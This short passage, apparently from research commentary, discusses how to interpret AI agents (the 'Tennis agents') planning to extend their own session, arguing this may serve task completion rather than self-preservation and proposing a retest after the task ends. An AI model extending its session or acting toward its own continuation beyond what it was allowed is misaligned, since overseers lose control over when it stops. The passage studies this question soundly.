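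Even if an agent successfully planned to extend its session, that wouldn't show that it values its own continuation. It might extend the session only to finish its task, so researchers should repeat the test after the task is complete. A local habit is enough to explain everything observed so far in the Tennis agents.
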